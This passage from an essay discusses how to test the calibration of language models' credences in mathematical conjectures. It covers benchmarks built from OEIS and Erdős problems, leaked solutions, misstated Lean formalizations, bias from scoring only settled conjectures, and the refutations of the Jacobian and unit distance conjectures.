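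Implications between equations suit this test because a true one has a proof and a false one has a counterexample, in the form of a magma. Many counterexamples are easy to find. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), 524 small magmas were enough to refute 13.6 million implications. A proof assistant such as Lean can check proofs of the true ones. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026) describes a program that searches for both proofs and counterexamples and earns credit only if an automatic judge accepts the result. The project's published answers may be in models' training data, so the researcher should generate longer equations and use a program of this kind to settle the implications between them.

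The researcher should choose the statements before the test starts and score all of them, whether or not the model ever solves them. Suppose 50 of 100 implications are true, and the model eventually proves 20 of the true ones and refutes 45 of the false ones. Only 31% of those 65 are true. If the researcher scored only those, an early credence of 50% in every implication would look 19 points too high, even though it matches the share of true implications in the full set.

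The early credences should also be compared with those of a reasoner that relies on deduction alone. Such a reasoner would give every implication the base rate until it found a proof or a counterexample, then move to 100% or 0%. Suppose that after 4,000 tokens a model has settled 200 of 400 implications and that half of the remaining 200 are true. The deductive reasoner would score 0.25 on those 200. If the model gives each of them either 70% or 30%, and is on the correct side of 50% for 70% of them, it scores 0.21. The difference is about three standard errors, so 400 implications would be enough to detect an advantage of this size.

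A simple program that uses only the length of the equations and the number of variables might do as well as the model. This would not count against the model, because a logical inductor is supposed to use such cues too. But if the program did better, the model would have missed patterns that were easy to find.

*Think or Not?* (2025) provides some evidence that models' early credences are informative. Models often gave the correct answer a high probability before they started to reason, and the probability rose as they reasoned. The rise was clearest in reasoning that ended in a correct answer, as one would expect when selecting for successes. A full test would include cases in which a model was confident early on but wrong.

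The same data can show whether a model changes its mind in a predictable direction. If a well-calibrated reasoner gives 70% to many statements and later settles them all, its credence rises by 30 points in 70% of cases and falls by 70 points in the other 30%, so the average change is zero. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure. They fitted the line

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × earlier credence

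and used the slope β₁ as the score. A positive slope means that the model tends to move further in the direction it already favoured. He and colleagues found this widely in forecasts of events, debates about values and reviews of academic papers, and models with higher scores tended to make less accurate forecasts. They relied on a second model to judge the first one's credence from its written reasoning.

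A researcher could also use settled mathematics to find out whether a model's credences were miscalibrated before or after it reasoned. Suppose its average credence in a group of statements rises from 70% to 80% as it reasons. If 80% of the statements are true, its initial credences were too low on average. If only 70% are true, the reasoning made it overconfident.

Random variation in the early credences can hide the effect. If a model gives 80% when it would usually give 70%, its next answer will probably be lower, which pushes the slope down. Suppose the model's usual credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 across statements, and the random variation around them has a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope is then too low by 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.2. To avoid this bias, the researcher can ask for the early credence in two sessions, and use one reading as the starting point and the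 other to calculate the change.

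## Testing credences on open conjectures

A researcher can score a credence in an open conjecture only after somebody proves or refutes the conjecture, which has often taken decades. In 2026 language models began to settle open conjectures in large numbers, so a researcher could now record a model's credences and score some of them within weeks. The studies published so far have instead measured how well a model predicts its own success.

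### Two different probabilities

A truth credence is the probability that a conjecture is true. A success forecast is the probability that a given system, with given tools and a given budget, will prove or refute it. If t is the truth credence, the two are related by

success forecast = t × P(system finds a proof, given true) + (1 − t) × P(system finds a refutation, given false).

A model could be 95% sure that Goldbach's conjecture is true and give itself one chance in a million of settling it. The opposite combination occurred when Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems that it expected to solve. One was the conjecture that a kind of surface area, which gives less weight to points far from the centre, is below 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. While drawing up the list, the model found that some high-dimensional cubes break this bound.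 For example, a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8 has an area of about 2.01. The model forecast a 99% chance of success because it had already solved the problem, but by then its credence that the conjecture was true should have been close to 0.

Khaitan and colleagues had the model choose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces with differential equations. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of solving each one. They later removed eight that were already solved, three that were not clear true-or-false questions, and two whose wording omitted a condition the original authors intended. The model worked on the problems for about three weeks, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. Its forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 0.617, or about 54 expected solutions, but it solved nine (0.103). Its Brier score was 0.351,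 worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50% or the 0.09 by always forecasting 10%.

The forecasts may still have been useful for ranking the problems. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one with probability 0.714, counting ties as half. But several problems were closely related, and the model solved some with the same argument. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this, on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for this probability ran from 0.41 to 0.91, so the ranking could have been no better than chance.

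None of these figures measures a truth credence. The nine solved problems include an identity that was proved, where the model had forecast an 85% chance of success, and a proposed bound that was refuted, where it had forecast 55%. Neither forecast shows whether the model expected a proof or a refutation. The other 78 problems all count as failures, but that doesn't show which of those conjectures are true. A success forecast always has an outcome by the deadline, because running out of time counts as failure, whereas a truth credence has one only if somebody settles the conjecture.

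Other researchers have recorded forecasts of whether conjectures will be solved. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) had a small model score conjectures in advance by how likely they were to be solved soon. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures that stronger models later claimed to prove and 0.26 for those they left unresolved, though the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* uses only a conjecture's age. The rule gives a conjecture that has been open for n years a probability of 1/(n + 2) of being solved in the next year. For 206 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, it predicts with 90% confidence that mathematicians will solve between 6 and 16 within three years, but it doesn't predict how many are true.

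Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that recorded how likely a model thought open conjectures were to be true before anyone settled them. Such a study may exist under other terms. Running one would take little equipment. *Prove or Disprove* (2004) listed over a hundred numerically checked but unproved claims about integer sequences, along with a web page for following their status. If the list had included a credence for each claim, readers could have checked those credences as the claims were settled.

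### What language models have settled

The best material for a test comes from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database where contributors also record conjectures. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*) started with 2,649 of its open conjectures. They used Google's Gemini model to select 500 that seemed interesting but not famous, and a Gemini-based program to translate them into Lean. They dropped eight for technical reasons, and their own proof-search system settled 44 of the remaining 492.

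*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few simple tools. A model could submit a proof of a conjecture or of its negation, and a program built on Lean checked the proof. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100 with a limit of $200.

In that sample, the results appear to split about evenly between proofs and disproofs. The difficult results were mostly proofs. Of the 22 conjectures that cost the most to settle, the models proved 16 and disproved 6. If the sample is typical, disproofs must be more common among the cheaper results. One likely reason is that a computer can sometimes find a counterexample quickly. Another is that some of the Lean statements were wrong.

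Some disproofs were far from obvious. In 2013 the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun asked how many of the numbers 2^k − k, starting from k = 1, one needs before every possible remainder on division by n has appeared. He conjectured that the answer is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. A model showed that this fails at n = 550,172, where one needs at least 17,135,927 numbers and the bound is at most 17,135,926. A reasoner that had seen the conjecture hold in many small cases would have been right to give it a high credence.

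Jenne and colleagues randomly sampled 200 conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and gave them to GPT models in up to three rounds. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new copy of the same model accepted 84% of these, but no specialist checked them. These results can't yet serve as the correct answers in a calibration test, because the solver and the reviewer could make the same mistakes.

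Harder conjectures are becoming usable too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures from problems that Paul Erdős posed or made popular, chosen because they seemed the most difficult and interesting. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them with a limit of $300 per problem, and four other models settled none. But according to Epoch AI's web page tracking the same problems, also titled *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. By November, it was therefore too late to record credences on a quarter of the problems before they were solved.

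### How a test of truth credences could run

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes a public library with 1,642 open research conjectures in Lean, which is published in fixed versions. A researcher could take one version, give a model without web access each conjecture in words and in Lean, and ask for three probabilities: that the conjecture is true, that a particular system will prove it for at most $50, and that the system will refute it for at most $50. The researcher would publish the dated answers before running the system on every conjecture with the same budget.

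The system can prove a conjecture only if it is true and refute it only if it is false, so a model's forecasts of a proof and a refutation limit its credence that the conjecture is true. If the model gives an 8% chance to a proof and 10% to a refutation, its credence must lie between 8% and 90%. If it gives 40% to a proof but only 30% to the conjecture being true, its probabilities are inconsistent, and a bettor could profit from them whatever happens.

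A quicker version could start with existing models. The models in *OEIS Open* finished training before Tsoukalas and colleagues published their proofs. As long as a developer keeps such a model available and unchanged, a researcher can still ask for its credence in each of the 492 conjectures. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a message to a mailing list for OEIS contributors, Adamczewski (2026) reports a total of 160 conjectures settled across all his experiments. The researcher would have those answers at once and could add others as they arrive.

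Asking for the credences would cost much less than finding the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 settled conjectures at an average cost of about $10 each. If each of the other 345 used its full $50 budget, the whole run cost almost $19,000.

Even 160 answers are fewer than the 190 or so needed to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points at one level of credence. The answers are also not independent, because Sun proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures, and many results on Adamczewski's list of the most expensive ones concern similar claims by Peter Bala about remainders after division by prime powers. A model that is right about one of Bala's claims will probably be right about others. The researcher could treat each family of claims as a group, and compare the model with a simple rule that gives every conjecture by the same person the same credence.

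The Erdős problems have fewer links, because Bloom chose them so that solving one should not immediately solve another. One exception concerns how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, though the usual axioms may leave it undecided, and the collection has a separate conjecture for each value. A proof of any one would settle all three, so together they provide only one outcome.

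### Leaked solutions

A model that has read the solution to a conjecture is no longer uncertain about it. Using open problems should avoid this difficulty, but it is hard to know which problems are open. The list in Khaitan and colleagues' study included eight solved problems, five of which the model had described as open. Jenne and colleagues filtered their conjectures twice to remove settled ones, yet nine of the proofs in their study concerned conjectures that a later preprint had settled.

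If a model has seen even a few of the answers, its better score can be mistaken for mathematical insight. Suppose 80 of 100 conjectures are true and a model assigns each a probability of 80%, for a Brier score of 0.16. If the model has read the answers to ten of them and correctly assigns each of those 100% or 0%, its score improves to about 0.144, although it is no better at judging the other 90.

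The usual remedy is to test models only on questions whose answers became known after their training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested calibration this way on prediction-market questions, and Epoch AI proposes the same kind of filter for the Erdős problems. At the end of October, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before any of the 17 solutions. For newer models, a researcher would have to remove conjectures solved before the cutoff. The rest would be harder on average, so a comparison of an old model with a new one should use only conjectures that were still open at both cutoffs.

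The statement itself can also reveal the answer. *Formal Conjectures* states an open yes-or-no question as the original claim. If somebody refutes the claim, *Formal Conjectures* replaces it with its negation and changes the label from open to solved. If a researcher downloaded the latest version and removed the labels, every statement with a known answer would therefore be true, and a model that always said "true" would get a perfect score on those statements. Using a version from before the first solution avoids this.

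Evidence that falls short of a solution is not a leak. A model may have read that a conjecture holds in the first billion cases, or that most specialists believe it, and a good reasoner should use both facts. But the model might then score well just by repeating the specialists' opinion. To check for this, a researcher could ask several specialists for their credences on the same day as the model and compare their scores with the model's.

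### Misstated conjectures

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses what a mathematician meant. One OEIS conjecture was that a sequence has a term for every positive n. The Lean version also included n = 0, and a model refuted it there. Another conjecture was that two sequences agree after a shift. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate.

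Firsching and colleagues report that contributors have corrected 291 misstatements in their library. At least 83% of these arose when someone translated a correct statement into Lean incorrectly. In other cases, the original author had made a mistake or left out a condition that seemed too obvious to mention. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

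Conjectures in ordinary mathematical language have similar faults. The counterexamples in Jenne and colleagues' study included the group with only one element and the graph with only one vertex. Whoever posed those conjectures may well have meant to exclude such cases. Khaitan and colleagues removed two problems with a similar fault. Each was missing a condition, and the model had found an answer that was correct only for the problem as worded.

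Misstated conjectures distort a calibration test disproportionately because they are easy to settle. Suppose a model gives 90% to each of 110 conjectures. Researchers have stated 100 of them correctly, and 90 of those are true. The other ten contain errors that make them false. Suppose a system then settles a fifth of the correctly stated conjectures, proving 18 and refuting 2, and also refutes all ten misstated ones. Only 18 of the 30 settled conjectures are true, so the model's credence looks 30 points too high, even though 90% of the correctly stated conjectures are true.

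Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5. This threshold is a good guide to which results to check first, but discarding every result below it would also remove conjectures that are simply easy. For example, one model's proof of a 2011 conjecture about even perfect numbers cost $3 and looks valid. Checking only the disproofs would create a different bias, because conjectures made trivially true by an error would stay in the test.

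It is therefore better to check every statement before any system tries to settle it. Bloom did this for the Erdős conjectures that a program had translated into Lean. For a larger collection, a researcher could use Khaitan and colleagues' method, in which one model translates each Lean statement back into English and another compares the translation with the original. In an early draft of their study, this check found errors in two statements.

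The researcher can also ask the model for separate credences in the intended conjecture and in the exact Lean statement. A model that notices the case n = 0 should give the Lean statement a low credence but may still give the intended conjecture a high one. A proof or disproof checked in Lean settles the Lean statement even if the translation is wrong, but it settles the intended conjecture only if a mathematician confirms that the two statements agree.

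### Selection by resolution

A perfectly calibrated model can look overconfident when it is scored only on settled conjectures, even if no answers have leaked and no conjectures are misstated. Suppose a model gives a credence of 80% to each of 100 conjectures, and exactly 80 are true. A proof-search system then settles 10% of the true conjectures and 50% of the false ones, because counterexamples are easier to find than proofs. It proves 8 true conjectures and refutes 10 false ones, so only 8 of the 18 settled conjectures, or 44%, are true.

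The Brier score on the settled conjectures is (8 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.8²) / 18 = 0.37, compared with 0.16 on all 100. A model that gave every conjecture 44% would score 0.25 on the settled ones and 0.29 on the full set, so a test that used only settled conjectures would rank it higher even though it is worse overall.

In general, if a share π of the conjectures is true, and the system settles a share a of the true ones and a share b of the false ones, then the share of true conjectures among the settled ones is

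πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

This equals π only if a = b, or if the conjectures are all true or all false. We have no reason to expect a and b to be equal, and their ratio can change with effort. In the first round of Jenne and colleagues' study, the models proposed 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs. In the third, which used a stronger model on the conjectures left over, they proposed 6 counterexamples and 11 proofs. The share of proofs among the claimed results was therefore 40% in the first round and 65% in the third. If all the claims were correct, a researcher who scored only the first round would have a much lower share of true conjectures than one who scored only the third.

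The most cautious response is to assume nothing about the unsettled conjectures. In the example, 82 of the 100 are unsettled, so the number of true ones could be anything from 8 to 90. This range includes the correct number, but it is too wide to be much of a test of an 80% credence.

A researcher who knew a and b, the rates at which the system proves true conjectures and refutes false ones, could correct for them. If a is 10% and b is 50%, eight proofs imply 80 true conjectures and ten refutations imply 20 false ones. The researcher could estimate both rates by running the same system on statements whose answers are known but absent from its training data. These statements would have to be as hard as the open conjectures, which is difficult to establish. If b were actually 25%, the same ten refutations would imply 40 false conjectures, and only 67% of the conjectures would be true rather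 than 80%. With so few proofs, their number would also typically vary by about 2.7 by chance, which changes the estimate of true conjectures by 27.

Another remedy is to ask in advance how likely the result is to be a proof if the system settles the conjecture within its budget. In the example, a reasoner that understands the system should answer about 44%, even though its truth credence is 80%. The researcher can score this answer fairly on the 18 settled conjectures, because the question is only about conjectures that the system settles. The answer also follows from the two success forecasts, since 8% / (8% + 10%) is about 44%. A model that answers 80% to both questions has probably ignored how much easier it is for the system to refute conjectures than to prove them. But this method tests only the 44% credence, not the truth credence of 80%.

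Selection may do less harm to comparisons between conjectures. Suppose the system has the same chance of settling each true conjecture, and five times that chance of settling each false one. Among settled conjectures, the odds of truth are then divided by five at every level of credence. A calibrated credence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 0.8 to 1, or 44%. A credence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which become 3.8 to 1, or 79%. Both credences look too high, but the conjectures with the higher credence are still true more often.

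A researcher could therefore test whether the model tends to give true conjectures higher credences than false ones, using the same kind of ranking measure as Khaitan and colleagues. This would show whether the credences contain information, but not whether they are too high overall. The test also assumes that the true conjectures that get settled seemed no more convincing at the start than other true conjectures. This is probably false, because a conjecture that is easy to prove is likely to seem more convincing from the start. The settled true conjectures would then have unusually high credences, making the ranking look better than it is.

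Larger budgets reduce the problem but are unlikely to remove it. In *OEIS Open*, the share of conjectures that a model settled rose by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued, raising the share from 44% to 94% would take five more tenfold increases, from $200 to $20 million per conjecture. Better models may be much cheaper, but the axioms may neither prove nor refute some conjectures, which would then stay unsettled at any price.

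A researcher can avoid selection completely by asking about a bounded version of each conjecture. Sun's conjecture, for instance, could become the claim that the inequality holds for every n up to one million. A computer can settle every such claim by a fixed date, so the researcher can score all the credences. The model would have to answer without running the calculation. The bounded claims test whether a model can predict how far a pattern continues, which is only part of judging a conjecture, because a pattern that holds up to a million may still fail later.

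### The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

In 2026, AI systems helped to refute two famous conjectures. The unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946, is about the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. It states that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved it. Adamczewski and Bloom distinguish the conjecture from the many obscure Erdős problems that AI systems had solved, because mathematicians had written numerous papers on it.

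The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial functions that take several complex numbers and return the same number of complex numbers. One example turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial function, which turns (x, y) into (x − y², y), undoes it. According to the conjecture, every such function whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than 0 can be undone by a polynomial function. On 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample with three variables, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5.

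Suppose that before July one model had given the Jacobian conjecture 95% and a second had given it 70%. The refutation would be only limited evidence that the first model's credences are too high. The first model gave 5% to what happened and the second gave 30%, so the refutation favours the second by a factor of six. If the models also gave 95% and 70% to other conjectures, each one that turned out to be true would favour the first by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Six true conjectures would be enough to cancel the refutation.

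This calculation assumes that the researcher chose the conjecture before knowing the answer. People now ask what models thought of the Jacobian conjecture because it turned out to be false. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about evidence from AI mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Choosing conjectures because their answers were surprising creates a similar bias. If a model gives 95% to each of 200 conjectures and is perfectly calibrated, about ten are false. Anyone who looks only at those ten will conclude that the model is badly overconfident.

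A list fixed in advance would make the two refutations more informative. Suppose the list had 50 famous conjectures, including these two, with independent outcomes. If a calibrated model gave each conjecture a credence of 95%, the expected number of false conjectures would be 2.5, so two refutations would be unremarkable. At 99%, the chance of two or more false conjectures is about 9%, and at 99.9% it is about 0.1%. Two refutations would therefore be strong evidence against near-certainty, even if the other 48 conjectures were all true, but they would hardly help to decide between 90% and 95%.

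The Jacobian conjecture would have been a good item for such a list. Firsching and colleagues had a Lean statement of it in their library before Alpöge announced the counterexample, and a formal proof later confirmed that the counterexample refutes that statement, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to fit the result. A researcher can still ask a model that finished training before July for its credence, but must also ask about the other conjectures on the list and wait for them to be resolved.

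The refutation also lets us test how a model changes its mind. Checking the counterexample takes only algebra. The determinant must be a nonzero constant, and two different inputs must give the same output, so the map has no inverse. A model that has checked this correctly should give the three-variable conjecture a credence near 0. The counterexample does not settle the two-variable case, although it may reasonably lower a model's credence there. Garrabrant and his co-authors had no rule for this kind of adjustment when they considered the twin prime conjecture.

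The model's own earlier answers can supply such a rule. A researcher could ask a model that has not been told about the counterexample how likely the two-variable conjecture would be if the three-variable one were false. In a separate session, the researcher would show the same model the counterexample and ask about the two-variable conjecture again. If the answer rises from 40% to 75%, either the details of the counterexample gave the model a reason to be more confident or the model did not update to its earlier conditional credence. To separate these explanations, the researcher could tell another copy only that the three-variable conjecture is false. That copy should answer about 40%, and the researcher can check this without knowing whether the two-variable conjecture is true.
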